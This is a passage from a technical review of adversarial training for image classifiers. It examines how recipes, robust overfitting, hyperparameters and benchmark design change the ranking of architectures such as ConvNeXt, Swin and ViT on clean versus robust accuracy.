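| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 75.18% | 56.28% |
| ConvNeXt-B, patch stem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 76.02% | 55.82% |
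| Swin-B | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 76.16% | 56.16% |

After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B on both clean and robust accuracy. After 250 epochs, ViT-B leads by 0.4 points on clean accuracy, while ConvNeXt-B still leads by 1.5 points on robust accuracy. Longer training had the opposite effect on the smaller versions of these networks, where it brought the clean and robust rankings into agreement.

A third attack step increased the number of passes by a third. It raised ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy by 0.14 points, or seven images, and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.72 points, or 36 images. That loss is larger than any gap in clean accuracy among the other four models trained for 250 epochs or more. With two steps, ConvNeXt-B trails Swin-B on both measures, though by only one image on robust accuracy. With three, it leads by six images on robust accuracy but trails by almost a point on clean accuracy.

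Training with more attack steps often lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. When ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem was trained for 50 epochs, going from one step to two lowered clean accuracy from 71.0% to 69.1% and raised robust accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5%. In 2024 Wang varied the number of steps in a short final stage of training for ViT-B. Clean accuracy fell from 75.0% with one step to 73.2% with two and 73.0% with three, while robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 50.6% to 52.3% and 52.5%.

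The type of attack used in training affects clean and robust accuracy even when the number of steps is fixed. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem and got 72.8% clean and 45.4% robust accuracy with two steps of PGD, and 71.0% and 46.5% with two steps of APGD. If one paper trains its network with PGD and another uses APGD, that difference alone can produce a ranking flip.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

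In ordinary training, the last checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) is usually close to the best. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is often not true of adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks, typically soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

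The table below converts their error rates to accuracies. "Best" means the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, and "final" is an average over the last five epochs. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

| Dataset and training | Best: clean | Best: robust | Final: clean | Final: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.1% | 56.8% | 86.6% | 48.6% |
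| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.1% | 55.0% | 85.0% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 52.7% | 28.1% | 54.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 89.8% | 61.0% | 90.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.0% | 37.3% | 49.5% | 14.5% |

In the first four rows, the best and final checkpoints of a single network form a ranking flip, because clean accuracy rises slightly between them while robust accuracy falls by 5.6 to 8.2 points. On ImageNet both accuracies fell, although the final figures varied widely from epoch to epoch. If a paper reported one architecture at its best checkpoint and another at its last, the first could appear several points more robust because of the choice of checkpoint alone.

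Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 for the training method TRADES, which looked like a large improvement over ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure relied on an early checkpoint. When they also stopped ordinary adversarial training early, the same architecture had a robust error of 42.3% under the same attack, slightly lower than that of TRADES.

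Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images gives the network an unfair advantage, so researchers should use separate validation images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the checkpoint they selected was only 0.2 points less robust than the best one. Singh and colleagues used 4,000 ImageNet images outside their test set. They used a one-step attack to select checkpoints for small networks, but needed ten steps for larger networks because several checkpoints scored almost the same under the one-step attack.

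Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found a large gap in robustness between the best and final checkpoints at every width. Wider networks were more robust at the best checkpoint, but at the final checkpoint error fell, rose and fell again as width increased (double descent). Over part of that range, the ranking of two widths can therefore depend on which checkpoint a paper reports.

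More data considerably reduces robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that this overfitting disappears on CIFAR-10 when training includes 500,000 extra images labelled by another model. Rice and colleagues also saw no severe overfitting with such images, but their network's robust accuracy fluctuated so much between epochs that the best checkpoint was 6.9 points above the final average.

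### Does longer training help?

Mo and colleagues found that doubling the training schedule from 40 to 80 epochs made neither ViT-B nor Swin-B more robust, and they warned that the extra epochs could do harm. But Singh and colleagues found that going from 50 to 300 epochs on ImageNet raised the robust accuracy of all six networks by between 2.0 and 5.7 points.

Robust overfitting is the most likely explanation for the difference. Mo and colleagues used small datasets and, in this test, only crops and flips, so their networks saw nearly the same images repeatedly. Singh and colleagues had over twenty times as many images as CIFAR-10 provides, and heavy augmentation varied them further. The data also seems to have limited training on CIFAR-10, since the ViT-L/2 that Wu, Song and colleagues trained with synthetic images in 2025 kept improving beyond 2,000 epochs.

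A schedule that is long enough for one dataset can therefore be too long for another, and the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to whether two comparisons are alike. The ranking of architectures can also change with the dataset. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 had 49.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a Swin of similar size had 44.0%, but on Imagenette the Swin led by 71.8% to 61.0%. This reversal is too large to dismiss, although the size of each gap is hard to interpret because the two kinds of network had different recipes on both datasets.

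### Short training as a guide to long training

*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that short runs can help in choosing a design, which would be impossible if changing the recipe always reordered architectures. The researchers trained more than 150 ImageNet models, most of them variants of a ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters. They explored the variants with "fast" adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack and lasts 15 epochs, or only 30 passes per image by the formula above. They then combined the most promising changes into a new family of networks and trained those with a standard recipe.

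The selected design kept its advantage under standard training. RobArch-S, the smallest member of the family, was 9.2 points more robust than a ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, it also had higher clean accuracy after similar training, at 70.6% against 65.9%. This is good evidence that researchers can find a strong design using fast training, but it doesn't show how the rejected variants would have performed with the longer recipe.

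The fast runs also produced few ranking flips. Peng and colleagues list 20 modifications with their clean accuracy and their robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. Compared with the unmodified ResNet-50, 14 raised both accuracies, three lowered both, and three raised one while lowering the other by less than 0.8 points. Larger filters and smooth activation functions were among the clearest improvements. Larger filters raised clean accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7% and robust accuracy from 30.4% to 34.7%. Bai and colleagues had also found smooth activation functions helpful.

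Fast training can nevertheless lead researchers to reject a good design. When Peng and colleagues reduced the filters in the ResNet's stem from 7×7 to 5×5 or 3×3, the network learned to resist the one-step attack used in training but had no robustness to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Singh and colleagues used 3×3 filters in the stem of ConvNeXt-T, trained it with two attack steps, and obtained some of the best results for its size. The networks differ in other ways, but catastrophic overfitting in a fast run is weak evidence against an architecture.

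### More data and larger networks

The ranking of two architecture families can also change with the scale of training. Wang reduced the computation needed for his large-scale experiments with a two-stage recipe called AdvXL. The first stage, which makes up most of the training, uses small images (112×112 pixels) and a weak attack. The short second stage uses full-size images and three attack steps. He compared ViT with ConvNeXt under this recipe, first on ImageNet alone and then with 400 million additional images from the web.

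| Training data | Model | Clean | Robust, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 73.9% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet and web images | ViT-L | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet and web images | ConvNeXt-L | 77.9% | 58.5% |

ConvNeXt leads on both clean and robust accuracy in the smaller experiment, and ViT leads on both in the larger one. Wang concludes that ConvNeXt's advantage shrinks with scale, but the data and the model size changed together. The two base models are also almost the same size, whereas ViT-L is about 50% larger than ConvNeXt-L, so some of ViT's lead in the larger experiment may come from its extra size.

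Using small images to save computation also limited which architectures Wang could compare. Swin performs well with ordinary training, but he could not train it on these images without modifying it, because the image representation in its last stage shrank to 3×3 positions while its attention windows cover 7×7.

Larger networks gained more from larger datasets. On ImageNet alone, Wang's ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than his ViT-L. With ImageNet-21k added and a longer training schedule for both, the gap grew to 2.2 points. A comparison on a small dataset may therefore understate the robustness of large models.

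Scaling laws describe such effects with a formula. Using WideResNets on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other symbols are fitted constants, some of which depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Since computation is roughly proportional to N times D, a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger network and more images. With good synthetic images, the best choice is to increase both at about the same rate, so a fourfold budget should go to a network about twice as large and about twice as many images. With poor images, more of the budget should go to the network.

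The formula implied that the leading CIFAR-10 model of the time, a WRN-70-16, was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third as many parameters, on more images. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about a point more than the larger network, with almost the same clean accuracy (93.1% against 93.3%). If both networks had been trained for the same number of epochs, the smaller one would have seen far fewer images than it did. Better synthetic data may also have contributed to its lead.

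The scaling study by Debenedetti and colleagues gives a more pessimistic estimate of the gains from computation alone. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust accuracy grew with computation to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation would raise robust accuracy from 55% to only about 56.3%. The loss function and weight averaging had a large influence when the networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. With a million synthetic images, these choices mattered less and model size mattered more, so comparisons of network size may depend less on the recipe when data are plentiful. Both scaling studies used only WideResNets, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that vision transformers on ImageNet have yet to be tested.

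## Shared or separately tuned hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate, the weight decay or the robustness weight. They can tune it separately for each architecture or use the same value for all of them, but a shared value, like a shared recipe, can work well for one network and poorly for another. Wu and colleagues showed this with networks that differ only in width.

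### Two widths at the same robustness weight

Tuning the robustness weight on a large network takes a lot of compute, so researchers often tune it on a small one and reuse the value. The usual value for TRADES on CIFAR-10 is 6, which Zhang and colleagues recommended in 2019. *SORA* (2026) still uses this value in all its TRADES experiments.

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with six weights on its robustness term, three times each. The table gives their results for networks 5 and 10 times as wide as the original design, with the spread over the three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

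| Weight | Width 5: clean | Width 5: robust | Width 10: clean | Width 10: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.44 ± 0.06% | 54.45 ± 0.16% | 84.90 ± 0.80% | 54.18 ± 0.39% |
| 9 | 82.77 ± 0.07% | 55.34 ± 0.17% | 84.13 ± 0.28% | 55.29 ± 0.45% |
| 12 | 81.59 ± 0.20% | 55.61 ± 0.04% | 83.59 ± 0.62% | 55.98 ± 0.13% |
| 15 | 80.69 ± 0.08% | 55.49 ± 0.15% | 82.81 ± 0.19% | 55.96 ± 0.09% |
| 18 | 79.97 ± 0.12% | 55.43 ± 0.12% | 82.21 ± 0.21% | 56.43 ± 0.17% |
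| 21 | 79.25 ± 0.23% | 55.31 ± 0.20% | 81.74 ± 0.12% | 56.07 ± 0.21% |

At the usual weight of 6, width 10 is ahead by 0.46 points on clean accuracy but behind by 0.27 on robust accuracy. Both gaps are smaller than the spread of the width-10 runs, so the reversal in ranking could be due to chance.

Width 5 is most robust at a weight of 12, and width 10 at a weight of 18. At those settings, width 10 leads by 0.62 points on clean accuracy and 0.82 on robust accuracy. Each gap exceeds the sum of the two networks' spreads, so this result is much better supported than the flip.

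Wu and colleagues chose the best weights from the same test results that they report, which slightly inflates both networks' scores. The network of width 10 is ahead on both metrics at every shared weight from 12 upwards, so its lead doesn't depend on that choice. A shared value can therefore give the same ranking as separate tuning, provided that it isn't too low for the wider network.

The flip at a weight of 6 also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested both widths with three other attacks, and width 10 was more robust under all of them. The most damaging of the three, FAB, left width 10 with 52.7% accuracy and width 5 with 52.1%. These tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy suggest that the wider network was already at least as robust at that weight.

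### A curve for each architecture

Changing the robustness weight moves a network along a curve of clean against robust accuracy. For width 10, raising the weight from 6 to 18 lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.3 points. Raising it past its best value lowers both accuracies.

The curve for width 10 lies above the curve for width 5 wherever the two overlap. For example, width 5 at a weight of 9 and width 10 at a weight of 15 both have 82.8% clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies are 55.3% and 56.0%. A comparison that takes a single point from each curve can hide this, and by choosing the points a researcher could produce a flip in either direction:

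| Weight for width 5 | Weight for width 10 | Lead on clean accuracy | Lead on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Width 10, by 0.5 points | Width 5, by 0.3 points |
| 12 | 6 | Width 10, by 3.3 points | Width 5, by 1.4 points |
| 6 | 18 | Width 5, by 2.2 points | Width 10, by 2.0 points |
| 12 | 18 | Width 10, by 0.6 points | Width 10, by 0.8 points |

Most comparisons of ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT give only one point for each network and recipe. In ARES-Bench, ConvNeXt-B has slightly higher clean accuracy than Swin-B and slightly lower robust accuracy. One would see this if the two networks had nearly the same trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy and training had put them at different points on it.

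Separate tuning also requires choosing what to tune for. Wu and colleagues maximise robust accuracy, regardless of how much clean accuracy is lost. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes maximising robustness while limiting the loss of clean accuracy to a fixed amount. If the two WideResNets had to keep at least 83% clean accuracy, the width-5 network would need a weight of 6, while the width-10 network could use 12. The width-10 network would then lead by 1.5 points on robust accuracy, almost twice its lead without the limit.

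### Why wider networks need a larger weight

Wu and colleagues explain their results in terms of perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted label the attack does not change, whether or not that label is correct. At a weight of 6, stability is 69.3% for width 1, 68.3% for width 5 and 67.3% for width 10. Stability also falls with width at all the other weights.

Clean accuracy rises by eight points from width 1 to width 5, which easily outweighs the loss of stability. From width 5 to width 10 it rises by only half a point, so a one-point loss of stability is enough to meet the condition for a ranking flip.

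A larger weight restores the lost stability. Robust accuracy is highest at a weight of 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10, where stability is 71.9%, 72.0% and 72.0% respectively. With stability almost equal, the wider networks have higher robust accuracy because their clean accuracy is higher.

To explain why stability falls, Wu and colleagues turn to the local Lipschitz constant K, the fastest rate at which the loss can change within the attacker's reach. An attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most εK:

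$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\big[L(x')-L(x)\big]\le \epsilon K,\qquad K=O(\sqrt{mH})$$

Here m is the width of the network and H its depth. The second formula comes from a proof for fully connected networks with ReLU activations. The gradient of such a network is a product of its weight matrices, with some units switched off. The size of this product is at most of order √(mH) at the random starting weights. The proof assumes that training moves the weights only slightly, so the bound still holds afterwards. Doubling the width multiplies the bound by about 1.4.

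This is weak support for the experiments because an upper bound on K can grow while K itself does not. The proof also requires ε to be smaller than a small constant divided by H⁶ and by a further factor that grows with width. For 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the proof covers only perturbations far smaller than those used in practice. Wu and colleagues provide better support by tracking the largest gradient that arose during the attack in training, which was generally larger in wider networks.

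Other theoretical results on width are mixed. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also derives a Lipschitz bound that grows with width and one that grows exponentially with depth. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, find that extra width makes their bound worse at first but better once the network has many more parameters than training examples. They average over random perturbations instead of taking the worst one, so their result does not directly contradict that of Wu and colleagues.

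### Adjusting the weight automatically

Wu and colleagues also propose a way to avoid a full search on each wide network. They assume that the best ratio between the two parts of the loss, the clean loss and the stability penalty, is roughly the same at every width. They first tune the weight λ on a very thin network and record the ratio ζ at the end of its training. While a wider network trains, they then update its weight after every batch of images:

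$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\Big(\lambda+\alpha\big(\zeta-\tfrac{\ell_{\text{clean}}}{\ell_{\text{stability}}}\big),\,0\Big)$$

If the stability penalty is too large relative to the clean loss, the ratio falls below ζ and the weight rises. The step size α is 0.1. Tuning the thin network took 18 GPU hours, and the table includes this time for the first and third methods.

| Width | Method | Final weight | Robust accuracy | GPU hours |
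|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reuse the thin network's weight | 6 | 54.45% | 38 |
| 5 | Try six weights | 12 | 55.61% | 120 |
| 5 | Automatic adjustment | 14.4 | 55.62% | 38 |
| 10 | Reuse the thin network's weight | 6 | 54.18% | 50 |
| 10 | Try six weights | 18 | 56.43% | 192 |
| 10 | Automatic adjustment | 16.4 | 56.46% | 50 |

For width 10, automatic adjustment matches the full search and takes about a quarter as long. One search on the thin network is enough for every width, so tuning widths 1, 5 and 10 this way takes 82 GPU hours in total, compared with 384 for three full searches.

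Wu and colleagues report the automatic method only for WideResNets, so it may not work for comparing other architectures, such as a ConvNeXt and a Swin. The best weight also depends on the training method. When they combined TRADES with a technique that perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images, the best of three weights for width 10 was 12. Compared with a weight of 6, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

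### Settings that differ without notice

Papers usually report and discuss the robustness weight, but they sometimes omit more ordinary settings. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, looked at these settings in 21 papers that used CIFAR-10. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Pang and colleagues took some of these values from the published code because the papers did not give them.

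Weight decay had a large effect on robust accuracy and almost none on clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%, while its clean accuracy went from 85.9% to 86.1%. A researcher who checked only clean accuracy could not tell that 0.0001 was a poor value.

Weight decay can also change the order of two networks. With TRADES, Pang and colleagues obtained these accuracies, again under AutoAttack:

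| Weight decay | WRN-34-10: clean | WRN-34-10: robust | WRN-34-20: clean | WRN-34-20: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 85.17% | 51.54% | 85.48% | 50.59% |
| 0.0005 | 85.48% | 53.80% | 86.43% | 54.39% |

The wider network has lower robust accuracy at 0.0002 but higher clean and robust accuracy at 0.0005. This resembles what Wu and colleagues found with a different hyperparameter. When Pang and colleagues repeated the WRN-34-10 run at 0.0005 five times, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so gaps of 0.6 and 0.95 points are probably not due to chance. However, the gaps also depend on the mode of batch normalisation. With a different mode, the wider network was 0.2 points ahead even at 0.0002.

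Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance. When an attack is computed during training, these statistics can come from the current batch ("train mode") or from a stored average ("eval mode"). Across six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.4 points in either direction. In train mode, a ResNet-18 had 0.3 points higher clean accuracy but 0.2 points lower robust accuracy than a SENet-18, a similar network that also learns to reweight its feature channels. In eval mode, the SENet-18 had higher clean and robust accuracy than the ResNet-18.

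Batch size gives an example with larger gaps. With batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1, the WRN-34-10 was 3.0 points more robust than the ResNet-18 under PGD-10. With batches of 512 at the same learning rate, it was 0.5 points less robust. When Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate fourfold to match the larger batches, the WRN-34-10 led again, by 2.1 points. The two networks shared every setting in each comparison, and a poorly chosen shared value was enough to put the larger network behind.

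Some architectural changes only work if another setting changes with them. Pang and colleagues tried seven alternatives to the ReLU activation function in a ResNet-18, and for four of them they got much worse results unless they cut weight decay to a tenth of its usual value. GELU lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 1.4 points. It had removed the robustness gap between a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet in experiments by Bai and colleagues. The two studies differ in dataset, network and training, so they do not show whether GELU helps in general.

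Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied two kinds of attacker who cannot see inside the network. One prepares perturbations on a substitute model, and the other sends images to the target network and observes its outputs. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to the first kind by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to the second by up to 28%. The best learning rate for a network may therefore depend on the attack researchers tune against.

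### A benchmark with separate tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 benchmark by Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, tunes each network's hyperparameters separately. They contrast this approach with earlier benchmarks, including RobustART, that applied one set of hyperparameters to every model.

The benchmark covers 40 backbones, or pre-trained networks, from 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million parameters. Heuillet and colleagues adapted each backbone to six small datasets of 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, using either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. They did this in three ways: updating the whole network for 50 epochs, updating it for 5 epochs, and updating only a new output layer for 50 epochs. This produced 1,440 trained models, and they tuned the learning rates, weight decay and learning-rate schedule for each one.

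They tested every model on five versions of the test images: clean images, images attacked under the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms, and images with common corruptions such as noise and blur. Five versions of six datasets give 30 tests, and two scores combine them. The Borda score of a configuration i, meaning a backbone with a loss, counts the places below it in each test:

$$B(i)=\sum_{v}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

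Here v runs over the 30 tests and m_v is the lowest rank in test v. With 80 configurations, one that came first in every test would have a Borda score of 2,370. The Borda score rewards consistently high placing but ignores the size of the gaps in accuracy. The sum score reflects those gaps because it adds up the 30 accuracies.

After 50 epochs of full training, a ConvNeXt-B with TRADES came first on both scores, and convolutional networks came first on each of the six datasets. Large convolutional and hybrid networks scored higher on average than large attention networks. The table shows some of the large networks, with the sum score divided by 30 to give an average accuracy. "22k" and "12k" stand for two larger versions of ImageNet.

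| Network | Pre-training | Borda: TRADES | Borda: adversarial training | Average accuracy: TRADES | Average accuracy: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 22k | 2,281 | 1,922 | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 22k, then ImageNet | 2,001 | 1,799 | 56.7% | 50.4% |
| CoAtNet-2 | 12k, then ImageNet | 2,127 | 1,544 | 62.5% | 48.0% |
| Swin-B | 22k, then ImageNet | 1,990 | 1,792 | 60.2% | 55.9% |
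| ViT-B | 22k, then ImageNet | 825 | 840 | 25.9% | 25.0% |

The choice of loss changes how architectures rank. The hybrid CoAtNet-2 beats Swin-B on both scores when both are trained with TRADES, but loses on both with ordinary adversarial training. Heuillet and colleagues found the same tendency across the benchmark. TRADES improved the average Borda score of convolutional and hybrid networks, while attention networks did about equally well with either loss. They suggest that convolutional networks overfit local patterns more and that TRADES counteracts this.

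The lead of convolutional networks is less secure than it appears from the overall ranking. With ordinary adversarial training, Swin-B has the highest average accuracy of all 40 backbones, although it comes third on the Borda score. The second and fourth rows of the table compare ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B after the same sequence of pre-training datasets. ConvNeXt-B is a few Borda points ahead with either loss, but Swin-B's average accuracy is 3.5 points higher with TRADES and 5.5 points higher with adversarial training. The benchmark also included ConvNeXt-B with seven kinds of pre-training and Swin-B with only one, which gave ConvNeXt-B more chances to come first.

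The ranking also depends on how much of the network researchers update and how long they train it. The winning ConvNeXt-B ranked 57th of 80 after only five epochs, and 18th when researchers trained only the output layer. The top-ranked networks in both settings had adversarial pre-training. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, ranked first after five epochs, and DeiT-S, an attention network, ranked first with output-layer training.

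Heuillet and colleagues did not tune one hyperparameter, the robustness weight of TRADES. They fixed it at 1 because ordinary adversarial training has no such weight and they did not want to give TRADES an extra advantage. This is reasonable for comparing losses, but less so for comparing architectures, since Wu and colleagues found that the best weight for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 rose with width, from 6 for their thinnest network to 18 for width 10. The difference between the effects of TRADES on convolutional and attention networks could therefore change at another weight.

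The benchmark also reports a mean correlation of 0.795, which covers more than the relationship between clean and robust accuracy. Heuillet and colleagues ranked the 80 configurations on each of the five versions of a dataset, computed Spearman's correlation for all ten pairs of versions, and averaged the absolute values over the pairs and the six datasets. Only four of the ten pairs include clean accuracy, and one of those compares it with accuracy under common corruptions instead of an attack. The other six compare accuracy under two kinds of perturbation. If those six averaged 0.85, for instance, the four with clean accuracy would average only about 0.71. Clean accuracy correlated most strongly with accuracy under common corruptions and least with accuracy under l1 attacks.

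### Equal computation or equal trials

When networks are tuned separately, researchers must decide how much tuning each one should get. Heuillet and colleagues gave every configuration 140 minutes on one GPU. Giving each the same number of trials instead would have given their largest networks far more computing time than the smallest. They argue that equal time is closer to the limits practitioners face.

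Under this rule, a slow network gets fewer trials, and the best of a few trials is usually worse than the best of many. The large networks in the benchmark did best despite getting fewer trials, so the tuning rule cannot explain their lead over small ones. It could matter more between networks of similar size that train at different speeds. Tuning was also rough for the smallest datasets, because Heuillet and colleagues judged each trial on a quarter of the validation images. For their satellite dataset, that means 63 images in 21 classes.

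The results of Wu and colleagues show that a comparison could depend on whether each architecture gets the same number of trials or the same amount of compute. They tried six weights for every width, and width 10 was more robust than width 5. Each trial took 20 GPU hours for width 5 and 32 for width 10. If each width had instead been given 72 GPU hours, and the researchers had tried weights in increasing order from 6, width 5 would have had three trials and reached its best weight of 12, with 55.6% robust accuracy. Width 10 would have had two trials, stopping at a weight of 9 with 55.3%. The narrower network would have appeared more robust, even though it is less robust when both widths get all six trials.

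As with training, giving each network the same amount of computation for tuning suits someone with a fixed budget. A claim about what an architecture can do requires tuning each network until further trials no longer improve it. A paper can support such a claim by reporting the best accuracy found so far after each trial.

Tuning that thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested 19,208 combinations of settings on three networks, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. They found that the best settings for ordinary training and for the adversarial training that follows it can differ. Using separate settings for the two phases reduced error by up to 80% on clean images and up to 43% on attacked ones. Results from faster forms of adversarial training also correlated strongly with results from slower ones,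 so researchers can save time by using the faster forms to narrow down the settings for each network.

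## Training every architecture in a design space

In most published comparisons, researchers choose which architectures to include, and their choice can affect which family appears to perform best. Researchers can instead define a design space, meaning all the networks that can be built from a fixed list of parts, and train every one. They then cannot leave out an inconvenient design, and they can check how well the networks with the highest clean accuracy perform under attack. Training every network takes so much computation that this approach is limited to small networks.

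### NAS-RobBench-201

*Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest such project, a benchmark called NAS-RobBench-201. NAS stands for neural architecture search, the automated search for good designs. Every network in the benchmark repeats a small cell with four nodes and six connections between them. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes values on unchanged, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct networks because many combinations are equivalent.

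Wu, Liu and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. They used three random seeds per dataset and the same recipe for every run: 50 epochs of adversarial training against PGD-7 at 8/255. The roughly 58,000 training runs took about 107,000 GPU hours, or a little under two GPU hours each.

On CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-20 is 0.985. The rankings by clean and robust accuracy match closely among the weaker networks but differ more among the best ones, which are the ones people would want to use.

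### What a high correlation leaves open

Suppose there are 100 networks, and the same ten are best on both metrics but in exactly opposite orders. The other 90 have the same order on both. Among the top ten, Spearman's correlation is −1. Over all 100 it is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 330}{100\times 9{,}999}=0.998$$

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks and n is the number of networks. The 90 weaker networks add nothing to the sum but greatly increase the denominator.

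By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.985 over 6,466 networks would be possible even if the best 1,265 were in reverse order. The network with the highest clean accuracy could even be the least robust. If the clean and robust rankings were otherwise identical, moving the least robust network to the top of the clean ranking would shift every other network by only one place, and the correlation would still be 0.999.

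Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, makes a similar point about using any easily obtained measure to choose between candidates. He calculates the largest loss that a given correlation allows, compared with picking the best candidate. In four large audits, 766 of 798 correlations put no limit on this loss. This is the worst-case loss, so the actual loss can still be small.

### The cost of choosing by clean accuracy

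For NAS-RobBench-201, the actual loss is small. Wu, Liu and colleagues ran three search methods on the CIFAR-10 results, letting each look up the accuracy of 150 networks. Random search takes the best of a random sample. Local search starts from one network and keeps moving to a better one that differs in a single operation. Regularised evolution makes random changes to good networks and discards the oldest networks. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

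| Search method | Accuracy used to choose | Clean | Robust, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Clean | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Local search | PGD | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Evolution | Clean | 79.1% | 47.6% |
| Evolution | PGD | 78.9% | 47.8% |
| Random search | Clean | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| Random search | PGD | 77.1% | 47.1% |

With every method, choosing by clean accuracy gives slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower robust accuracy. For local search, the differences are 0.2 and 0.3 points, or 20 and 30 of the 10,000 test images. The network with the best average robust accuracy in the whole space has 48.2% under PGD, so choosing only by clean accuracy would typically lose 0.4 points. The search method matters more, since replacing random search with local search improves both accuracies by at least 0.8 points.

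Clean and robust accuracy are so closely correlated partly because networks built from the same operations do well on both. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 mostly use 3×3 convolutions, with a skip connection from the cell's input to its output, much like a residual block. Networks with many empty connections do badly on both metrics. The most robust network with no empty connections has 79.5% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy, whereas the most robust one with four has 53.2% and 31.9%. Including such weak networks raises the correlation, although no one would consider using them.

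### Why undefended networks are a poor guide

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient to rank architectures by attacking ordinarily trained versions. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, had already attacked the same 6,466 networks after 200 epochs of ordinary training. Wu, Liu and colleagues compared the two sets of CIFAR-10 results. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a single-step attack.

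| Accuracy after ordinary training | Spearman correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.970 |
| Under FGSM, 8/255 | 0.937 |
| Under PGD, 8/255 | 0.382 |

Robust accuracy under PGD after ordinary training is the worst of the three predictors, and clean accuracy is the best. The likely reason is that a strong attack at 8/255 leaves most undefended networks with almost no accuracy, while clean accuracy still separates weak networks from strong ones. When robust accuracies are that low, the networks' order depends on a few images or on how well the attack happens to work on each network.

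Smaller perturbations leave more accuracy to compare, but the ranking then depends heavily on the attack. At 1/255, Jung and colleagues used local search to find networks with high clean accuracy or high accuracy under FGSM:

| Accuracy used to choose | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% |
| FGSM | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% |
| Best in the space on each measure | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% |

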